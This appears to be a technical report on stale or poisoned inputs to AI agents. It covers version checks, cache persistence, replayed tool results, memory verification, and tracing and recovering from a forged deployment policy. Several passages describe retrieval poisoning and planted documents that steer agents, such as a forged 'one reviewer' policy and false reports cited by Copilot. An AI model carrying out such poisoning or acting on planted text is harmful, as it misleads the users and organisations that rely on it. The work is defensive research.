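One agent often plans a release that another carries out later. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, point out that the second agent can have the current requirement in memory and still follow a plan based on the old one. In the 30 workflows they ran without any check, only three executing agents held an outdated requirement, but 15 held the current one and still took the wrong action from the old plan.

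Their system, PlanFence, stores with each plan the identifiers of the inputs behind it. It releases an action only if

F(x) = C(x) = H(x) for every declared input x,

where F(x) is the version behind the plan, C(x) is the version that the executing agent holds, and H(x) is the version that the input's owner reports as current. In the running example, F is version 1 and H is version 2, so the release stops even if the executing agent has already loaded version 2. PlanFence then allows one new plan, and blocks the action if that plan fails the check too.

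In 30 live workflows where a requirement changed after planning, PlanFence issued no outdated action and completed every task. A comparison system took the outdated action all 30 times, but it was a weak baseline because it refreshed its memory only after choosing the action. A fairer version refreshed before choosing and took the right action in 28 cases. It still completed none of the tasks, because a downstream agent with the old requirement undid the correct action. A team should therefore pass the version record to every agent in the chain. The live tests used only one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

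PlanFence can compare only the inputs that the application declares. If a release also depends on an undeclared list of exceptions, it will still pass the check after that list changes.

### Old text in the model's cache

Reading the current policy may not be enough if the model's software still holds the old one. To save time, serving software keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Zhang, Jing and colleagues deleted turns from conversations in an archived ChatGLM2 chat application. The turns disappeared from the visible transcript but stayed in the cache in all nine runs. Clearing the whole cache removed them, but the model also lost the rest of the conversation. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining text solved both problems in all six conditions tested.

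A fault in vLLM, a program for serving models, carried through to the model's tool calls. Two customers shared a cached system prompt, and an interrupted load left index entries for text that the software had never written to the cache. In all ten runs, the model then produced a well-formed tool call for the second customer that named the first. The researchers recorded these calls without executing them. Their repair removed the invalid entries and reset the model's position in the text, after which all ten calls named the right customer. Either change alone left one of the two faults in place. On a wider set of seven fault cases, their repair handled all seven, while a patch proposed to the vLLM project handled two.

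After a policy change, the release agent should start a new prompt from the current text. Deleting version 1 from a conversation in progress is riskier, because the team would have to rely on every cache to reflect the deletion.

### Why a time limit isn't enough

A simpler control accepts a reading of the policy only for a limited time. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, a framework for deciding when evidence may change an agent's recorded beliefs, defines evidence r as fresh at time t if

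0 ≤ t − time(r) ≤ Δ,

where time(r) is its authenticated time of issue and Δ is the longest acceptable age. The lower limit rejects evidence dated in the future, such as a forged policy with next year's date.

With Δ set to 15 minutes, the agent's 10:00 reading passes at 10:07 because it is only seven minutes old, even though version 2 replaced version 1 at 10:05. A five-minute window would have caught this case. It would still miss a case where the agent read the policy at 10:02, a new version replaced it at 10:05, and the release followed ten seconds later. Only a window of zero would catch every case, and that means reading the policy again at the moment of action.

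The window limits the damage. Nobody can obtain a valid reading of version 1 after 10:05, so no release under it can go out after 10:20. This works only if time(r) is when the software last confirmed the policy's status. If time(r) were the publication date, a 15-minute window would reject every policy 15 minutes after publication.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues argue that no fixed timeout can replace the version comparison, because a short one rejects approvals that a person took time to consider and a long one lets quick edits through. Alqithami adds that checking whether evidence is fresh doesn't show whether it belongs to the current task, which needs a separate test, or prevent it from being used repeatedly while it is still fresh. An approval for one release could therefore be reused for a second release ten minutes later.

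### Replayed tool results

In an October study, *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused genuine, unaltered tool results by giving them to an agent in the wrong context. For example, an agent that should cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837 from another task and cancels 1837 instead. Queues, caches and recovery systems can cause such mix-ups without an attacker.

Their benchmark covers 19 scenarios, including email, payments and software releases, and four kinds of error: a result from another task, a result that was valid before something changed, a repeated result that triggers the same action twice, and results in the wrong order. A separate program then checks whether the agent left the sandbox in the wrong state.

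The main test used results from another task and covered eight models, three agent frameworks and seven scenarios. On average, 64.9% of trials ended in the wrong state. The rate was 1.9% for Claude Opus 5, 21.9% for Qwen3.8-Max, 87.6% for GPT-5.5 and 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The choice of model explained about 74% of the variation and the choice of framework less than 1%.

These rates probably overstate the risk for an agent with stricter instructions. In the email case whose prompt the paper prints, the user almost invites the mistake by telling the agent that it may act on an already approved item if the current check is still running.

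Agents had more trouble rejecting outdated results about the right object. In the file-sharing scenario, 22 of the 24 combinations of model and framework failed every trial. Qwen3.8-Max made no errors there with results about the wrong file, but failed every time with outdated results about the right one. The release agent faces the same difficulty, since an old reading of the deployment policy still concerns the right object.

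The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 freshness fields for a replayed file-sharing approval. These fields contained the approval's age and the version of the system's state when the tool produced the approval.

| Situation | Wrong actions in ten trials |
|---|---|
| Very old result, freshness fields hidden | 10 |
| Very old result, freshness fields shown | 6 |
| File's state changed, approval not marked as revoked | 10 |
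| Approval marked as revoked | 2 |

Showing the fields stopped the agent in only four of ten trials. With so few trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the remaining error rate runs from 31% to 83%. Still, the result is consistent with the weak response to dates in other tests. Even an explicit revocation didn't stop every wrong action.

Three checks in the software that runs the tools each eliminated the errors in the email and file-sharing tests without blocking legitimate actions. Call-ID binding accepts a result only for the request that produced it. A one-shot ticket authorises a single action. A state epoch is a counter that goes up when an object changes, so an action based on an older count fails. Tickets and epochs hardly changed GPT-5.5's behaviour. It still attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, but the software blocked those attempts. Checking only that a result concerned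 the right object didn't stop repeated actions.

With these checks, the release agent could use each approval for only one release. The approval would have to come from a policy reading made for that release, and it would become invalid if the policy version changed. Resistance to malicious instructions is a poor substitute for these checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made no errors when the researchers inserted an explicit instruction to act on the wrong item, but they often acted on the same result without the instruction.

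### When the agent can check only some of its memories

An agent with a long memory may be unable to recheck everything before it acts. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (August 2026) gave agents six one-line memories, each linked to its source, and let them check two. One memory recorded that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and must not be used again. A newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, and an agent that followed the link would receive both the original record and the newer one. The agent then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, and the discount was the obvious option.

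The memory's wording strongly affected whether agents checked it. They followed its link in 20% of 900 responses when it stated the bad outcome and the prohibition, and in 67% when neutral text replaced both. Nakayashiki doesn't establish why, but a firm rule may look settled to the agents.

When the agents chose both of their checks themselves, 116 of 150 decisions followed the withdrawn rule. They checked the memory containing the correction in only 32 cases. They decided correctly in all 32, compared with 2 of the other 118. When the software forced one of the two checks onto that memory, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 of 150.

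In a later run, agents checked the right memory more often when they were allowed more checks, rising from 5% of the time with one check to 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. With only two checks, an instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. The instruction may work less well elsewhere, because in this test the outdated rule was also the one that blocked the most tempting action. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory had no measurable benefit.

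The release agent has the opposite problem, because a stored note that one reviewer is enough permits the release instead of blocking it. Nakayashiki's earlier work found that agents concentrate their checks on memories that support their current plan, so they might check such a note more often, but it is safer not to depend on that. Software can compare the identifiers of every document a release relies on without the model having to read any of them, so there is little reason to ration these checks.

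### Changes that no record mentions

Comparing versions doesn't detect when a document stops applying without being edited. If a traveller changes destination, an earlier train recommendation becomes useless, even though no record cancels it. In the release agent's case, the policy might exempt internal tools from the second review. When a team opens one of these tools to customers, the exemption no longer applies to that tool, but the policy's version and fingerprint stay the same.

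*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that rejoin a team after an absence. TRACE scans the events the agent missed for any that might undermine its memories. A model then judges each possible conflict, such as the one between the new destination and the old train. Surviving memories must also pass checks on authorisation, dates, source and relevance to the task. If the remaining material doesn't cover the agent's open duties, TRACE stops the agent from rejoining or starts it afresh.

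On a test of such unstated changes, TRACE beat the best alternative in the main comparison with all three models:

| Model | TRACE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 52% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54% | 27% |

Removing the search for unstated conflicts lowered Qwen's score by 26 points. In another test on memories after a misleading group discussion, TRACE kept 93% to 98% of valid information and rejected 98% to 99% of invalid information. TRACE gave no consistent benefit when updates were explicit.

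With two of the three models, TRACE still got nearly half the answers wrong on unstated changes, so it shouldn't be the only check on whether a production release is safe. It also used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. On a smaller subset, CUPMem, which works out the consequences of each change when storing it, scored 81% against TRACE's 59% but used four times as many tokens as TRACE. Accuracy also depended on the length of the absence, falling from 73% to 43% between the early and late groups of cases.

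If a team knows which facts a rule depends on, it can record some changes that would otherwise go unstated. For example, if the exemption depends on a tool being internal, the release server can treat the tool's entry in the service catalogue as another declared input and compare its version too. A model can then search for conflicts as a backup, in case nobody listed a dependency. If it finds a possible conflict, that is a reason to ask a person.

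### Which actions justify which checks

Checking the version again before each action adds little delay. In tests that replayed mobile-network delays, PlanFence added a median of 143 to 237 milliseconds per action, compared with about 600 for a single model call. Sending every change to all agents added less delay when changes were rare, with 52 milliseconds per action at the lowest rate tested. Deployment policies change rarely, but a lost update message would leave the agent with the old version, whereas a failed version check can stop the release.

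A check is worthwhile if p × L > c, where p is the chance that the rule has changed, L is the time lost by acting on the old rule, and c is the time the check takes. With p at 1 in 37,500, a 0.2-second check is worthwhile if a wrong release would lose the team more than about two hours. A five-minute human approval would need a loss of more than 3,100 hours. The seven-minute gap alone therefore rarely justifies a person's time, but the risk of a forged or mistaken policy might.

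A second source helps only if it can fail separately from the first. Suppose an action needs confirmation from k of K sources, and an attacker controls each one independently with probability q. Alqithami shows that the chance of enough false confirmations is at most

Σ C(K, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to K.

With three sources, two required confirmations and q at 5%, the limit is 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single source. The calculation assumes that honest sources never confirm a false claim. That assumption fails if two pages were copied from version 1, or if two managers rely on the same forged email.

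For the release agent and similar systems, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Action | Check before acting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about the policy | Status filter during the search | Little beyond the search itself |
| Deploy to a test system | Status confirmed within the last 15 minutes | The old rule can apply for up to 15 minutes after a change |
| Release to production | Version comparison at dispatch | About 0.2 seconds, and releases stop if the policy store is down |
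| Delete backups, export personal data or turn off a security control | Independent second source and a named person's approval, then a version comparison | Minutes to days, and staff time |

In the last row, the version comparison comes after human approval because waiting for a person makes the gap longer. If the policy has changed in the meantime, that person has to look again.

Frequent changes can also stop work altogether. When relevant inputs changed twice a second and making a new plan took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials. Company policies don't change that fast, but a list of open incidents might, so a team should declare only the inputs that affect the action.

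### Why retrieved text should not grant permission

A current version identifier doesn't establish that an action is allowed. Chen, Wang and Brinton say that their check doesn't establish authorisation. If permission depends on how the model reads a document, any text that reaches the prompt can influence whether the action is allowed, including a supplier's file or a forged version 3.

The release agent can use retrieved text to explain the policy, find a missing reviewer and propose a release. The release server should then count the reviews itself and compare the count with the requirement in its protected settings. If a planted page convinces the agent that one reviewer is enough, the agent may request the release, but the server will refuse it. Retrieved text can safely make the agent more cautious, for example by warning of a fault, although an attacker could use false warnings to delay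 releases.

Some agent designs build in this separation. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, which separates planning from execution and checks tool calls against explicit policies. *SPA* (2026) covers agents that keep material between queries. Its plans use a small formal language that allows stored material to enter only at a marked retrieval step. Software can therefore trace which stored items feed which tool calls, and a team could reject any plan in which the required number of reviewers comes from a retrieved document.

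Somebody still has to keep the server's settings in line with the policy. Generating them automatically from the signed policy would ensure that they match, but the settings could then no longer serve as the independent source that catches a wrong number before publication. A requirement such as "adequate testing" can't be expressed as a setting. The agent can collect the test results, but a person has to decide whether they are good enough.

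## Withdrawing a bad document and tracing what it affected

Suppose the insider's version 3 of the deployment policy, which requires only one reviewer, passes every check, and the release agent works from it for most of a day before the head of engineering notices. Deleting the page leaves the chunks in the index, the cached answers and the agent's own notes in place. It may also destroy the text the team needs to work out which releases went out under the wrong rule.

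### How long Copilot used a deleted document

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a commercial product can keep using a document after it is deleted. They tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from documents in the company's SharePoint storage. In their scenario, an employee shares a false sales report and then deletes it. Copilot still tells an executive that sales are falling and cites the deleted report. The citation links to a "not found" page, so the executive can't check the report or see who wrote it.

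To measure the delay, the researchers asked the same question over and over until the answer changed.

| What they removed | How long Copilot's text answers still used it |
|---|---|
| A false document | 42 seconds |
| The false text, leaving the document in place | 74 seconds |
| A genuine document | 164 seconds |
| The genuine text, leaving the document in place | 183 seconds |

The delay arose because Copilot searched an index that it refreshed only periodically. A compliance check ran before each answer went out, but it didn't test whether the source still existed.

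A release agent can approve several releases in three minutes, though the same delay may not matter to somebody reading sales figures. The delays come from one test setup in 2024, so they are weak evidence about Copilot today or a larger store. In the same setup, a new false document took 74 seconds to affect answers when the store held 100 related documents, and five false documents planted among 500 took 336 seconds. A team can measure its own delay by publishing a harmless test document, deleting it and repeating a question about it.

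A false claim can also remain after every copy of the original document is gone. If the executive pastes Copilot's answer into a new report, Copilot will index that report too. The attacker can then delete the first document, leaving the claim in a report written by an honest author.

### A corrected source and a stale index

Eric's refund-policy demonstration from August 2026 shows where a withdrawal can stall, though it is an engineer's test on one synthetic document, not a study. It separately tracks the source, which lists the version in force, and the copy that the search reads. Eric ran five queries in each of four states.

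| State | In force at the source | In the search copy | Queries that read the 180-day version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |
| Poisoned | 180 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Revoked, not rebuilt | 30 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Revoked and rebuilt | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |

An administrator who checks only the source would miss the stale index. A monitor that only compares the source with the index would not detect the poisoned state, because both then contain the wrong policy.

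All 20 runs matched predictions that Eric had fixed beforehand. The predictions covered only which text reached the model, not what the model answered. The setup had no vector database or persistent search service, so a production system has more places where old text can remain.

### The recovery procedure

The order of the steps matters, because some of them destroy what others need.

1. Stop serving the document. The head of engineering marks version 3 as revoked, and the search filter excludes it. The team moves the text to locked storage that no agent can search instead of deleting it. The usual failure is a route that skips the filter, such as a product that ignores revocation marks. It shows up as reads of version 3 in the retrieval log after the withdrawal. The agent now has no valid policy and should hold releases until step 6.

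2. Find every derived copy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the places to look: summaries, indices, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans, shared files and outputs sent to other systems. Searching by version identifier finds the copies that kept one. A reworded note such as "one reviewer is enough" has none, so the team must also search for the claim itself. A missed note shows up when an agent justifies a release from its memory or a ticket instead of the policy.

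3. Rebuild the index, then clear the caches. In the opposite order, the old index can refill the caches within seconds. It is safest to build a new index beside the old one and switch all searches over at once. If one server keeps the old index, the same question will get different answers on different attempts.

4. Ask the original question again. The tester should use the exact words that produced the wrong answer, then a few rewordings, and inspect the retrieved passages as well as the answer. A model can answer correctly with version 3 still in its prompt. A test can also pass too early, before the overnight job has found a stray copy and indexed it again. The team should therefore repeat it after that job and after the longest cache lifetime. The survey adds that the check should cover the same list of copies as the clean-up. With a fresh list, an item that nobody cleaned might drop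 out unnoticed.

5. Identify the affected answers and actions. Teams tend to review only the cases that somebody complained about, or to stop at the moment of withdrawal. Comparing the review list with the release server's records exposes the gap, because a one-reviewer release will appear in the records but not on the list.

6. Restore the last good version. The head of engineering publishes the text of version 2 as version 4. Agents that check for rollback attacks would refuse the old file under its old number. Restoring the whole store from a backup can also revert other policies, which shows up as unrelated documents returning to earlier versions.

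### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

Step 5 is mostly a database query if the agent's software recorded which versions it read. Without that record, the team has to infer the source from the wrong answer.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, built a system called RAGOrigin for this. It starts with a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, and works in three stages:

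1. It ranks the store's texts by similarity to the question and takes them in groups, five at a time in the tests. The model answers the question from each group. This continues until half the groups no longer produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates.
2. Each candidate text u gets three scores. ES is its embedding similarity to the question, SC is how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and GC is how probable the text makes the wrong answer. After putting the three on a common scale, RAGOrigin averages them:

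   responsibility(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3.

3. A clustering step splits the candidates into two groups and blames the one with the higher average.

Across nine attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of the candidates correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts and missed almost none of the planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded on at most 1% of questions. A trace took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

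An older tool, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge which texts are responsible. On Natural Questions, it missed 61% to 80% of the planted texts in four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. The researchers attribute the misses to instructions in those texts that also misled the judging model.

RAGOrigin's results may not carry over to the release agent. The main tests planted five texts per question, written to steer the answer. The insider's version 3 is one text that differs from version 2 by a word, so the first two scores would be nearly the same for both versions, and telling them apart would depend almost entirely on the third. The clustering always produces two groups, so it will mark some text as responsible even when every text is genuine. For that case, the researchers suggest asking the model the question without any documents. If it still gives the wrong answer,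 the model itself is the likely cause. RAGOrigin identified 97% of such errors this way.

The method relies on honest reports, so an attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get a genuine policy removed. Zhang, Xin and colleagues therefore recommend that a person verify reports. They also limit the method to single questions, not longer conversations.

RAGOrigin searches the store as it is at the time of the investigation. The researchers added ten relevant texts per question between the error and the trace, which made little difference. But if a team deletes the bad text before the trace, the search cannot find it. A team that lacks logs should therefore run the trace on a copy of the store from before the clean-up.

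A method from June 2026 looks for the influence of individual words. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, call it TRACE, but it has no connection with the TRACE for agents that rejoin a team. For each token's embedding xᵢ in a retrieved passage, it calculates

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ,

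where y is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a small change to the token would strongly affect the model's readiness to answer. If the same influential words recur in several passages, and a second round of the calculation confirms them, the software flags the whole set of search results.

With balanced settings, this caught 88% of poisoned result sets and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. In a comparison at more sensitive settings, it took about one to nine seconds per question, depending on the model. False alarms rose to 39% when several genuine passages supported the same answer, although that test had only 17 questions. Genuine pages in a company's documents normally agree, so this is a serious weakness.

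When attacks are rare, false alarms far outnumber real detections. If one result set in 1,000 is poisoned, 10,000 searches include ten poisoned sets. The method would catch about nine of them and raise roughly 1,300 false alarms. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore propose it as a first screen, not as an automatic block. It also needs access to the model's weights to calculate gradients, and it wasn't tested on attacks that plant a single document. Despite the title, it runs before the model answers. It can suggest which answer an attacker wanted, but it doesn't reconstruct an old decision.

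### What a log of versions adds

For recovery, a plain record of the versions the agent read is more useful than either method. The team can look up every decision that had version 3 in its prompt, including the ones nobody has complained about. RAGOrigin needs a reported error to start from, so it would miss a wrong approval that nobody noticed. The lookup also works after the document is gone, requires no GPUs, and doesn't depend on how the insider worded the text.

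The log has no records from before it was turned on, and it misses copies that lost their identifiers. It can show that the agent received version 3, but not that version 3 changed the decision.

In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) combine a log with an experiment to find which retrieved text caused an error. Their software saves the document identifiers, the chunk boundaries and the full prompt. In their example, a system names Sydney as Australia's capital because one of three retrieved passages says so. The software replays the prompt, hiding passages, then sentences, then shorter pieces, until it finds a short span whose removal changes the answer. By default, each round tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve shorter pieces.

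For version 3, such a replay should identify the words "one reviewer". This would help in a disputed case, or when a long page contains one planted sentence and the team wants to keep the rest. Replay is less suitable for deciding which releases to review, because a model may respond differently the second time. The team should review every decision for which the model received the bad version.

### The risks of restoring an earlier state

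Returning everything, including the agent's memory and unfinished tasks, to a checkpoint from before version 3 doesn't reverse the agent's effects on outside systems. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning the software to the checkpoint and running a compensating action, if one exists, for each outside effect since then. For example, a team can undo a release by deploying the previous build, but it can't unsend an email or recover a backup that the agent deleted.

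*ACRFence* (2026) tested what happens without that second part by restoring an agent to a checkpoint just before a bank transfer it had already made. The agent paid again in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without a restore. The bank's software rejected repeated reference numbers, but the restored agent generated a new number each time, which shows that a duplicate check can fail when the agent chooses the identifier. The bank was simulated and the test used one agent setup, so the 100% rate isn't an estimate for other systems.

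Permissions can come back in the same way. *ACRFence* describes single-use approvals that reappear in a restored agent's state with no record that the agent has used them. Restoring the release agent to 08:55 might recover an approval that it used at 11:00, or a contractor's access that an administrator revoked at noon. The list of current permissions, the used approvals and the record of completed actions should therefore stay outside the checkpoint. The receiving service, rather than the agent, should track which approvals have been used.

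These problems don't require an attacker. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) covers 1,735 runs on five checkpoint systems and reports that recovery failures were common even with intact checkpoints. It identifies five causes:

- The checkpoint omits part of the agent's state.
- Its parts come from different moments.
- The outside world has changed since.
- The model makes different choices when it repeats the work.
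- An outside action left no record.

Research so far offers little help with withdrawing a bad document or tracing what it affected. In their June 2026 survey, *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues reviewed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 included any mechanism for rolling back decisions that stored information had affected, while 269 dealt with retrieving it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The survey is not a complete count, but its searches targeted work on rollback, so a poor search probably doesn't explain the low number.

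*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure and identifying irreversible actions in advance. The release agent's owners could practice by withdrawing a harmless test policy every few months. In a real incident, they should correct the policy and the affected releases one by one, and restore the agent's whole state only if its memory is too damaged to clean.

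### A withdrawal with times

The times and counts below are invented. The agent receives ten release requests an hour, and the release server accepts the agent's approvals without counting the reviewers itself.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Version 3 takes effect and enters the index |
| 14:00 | The head of engineering withdraws it |
| 14:20 | Searches switch to the rebuilt index |
| 14:55 | A cached search result supplies version 3 for the last time |
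| 15:30 | The agent relies on a saved note that one reviewer is enough, which is the last stale read |
| 17:00 | The team finishes its checks and publishes the text of version 2 as version 4 |

Before the withdrawal, the agent handled 50 requests under version 3. Another 15 arrived between 14:00 and 15:30. The agent held ten of them because it found no valid policy, but handled the other five using stale text: three from the old index, one from the cache and one from the note. The team therefore has to review 55 decisions, including the five made after 14:00.

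Without a log, the team would not know that the last stale read was at 15:30. They could be sure only that the system was clean at 17:00, so they would have to examine all 80 requests since the morning.

Of the 55 releases, 43 had two reviewers and would also have passed under version 2. The other 12 had only one reviewer. Three of those are still in the queue, so the team can cancel their approvals. Nine are already in production, and each needs a second reviewer now. If that reviewer finds a fault, the team undoes only that release.

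The team can cross-check against the release server's own records, which should contain the same 12 one-reviewer releases. A thirteenth would mean that another copy of version 3 is still in use, and the team would have to go back to step 2.
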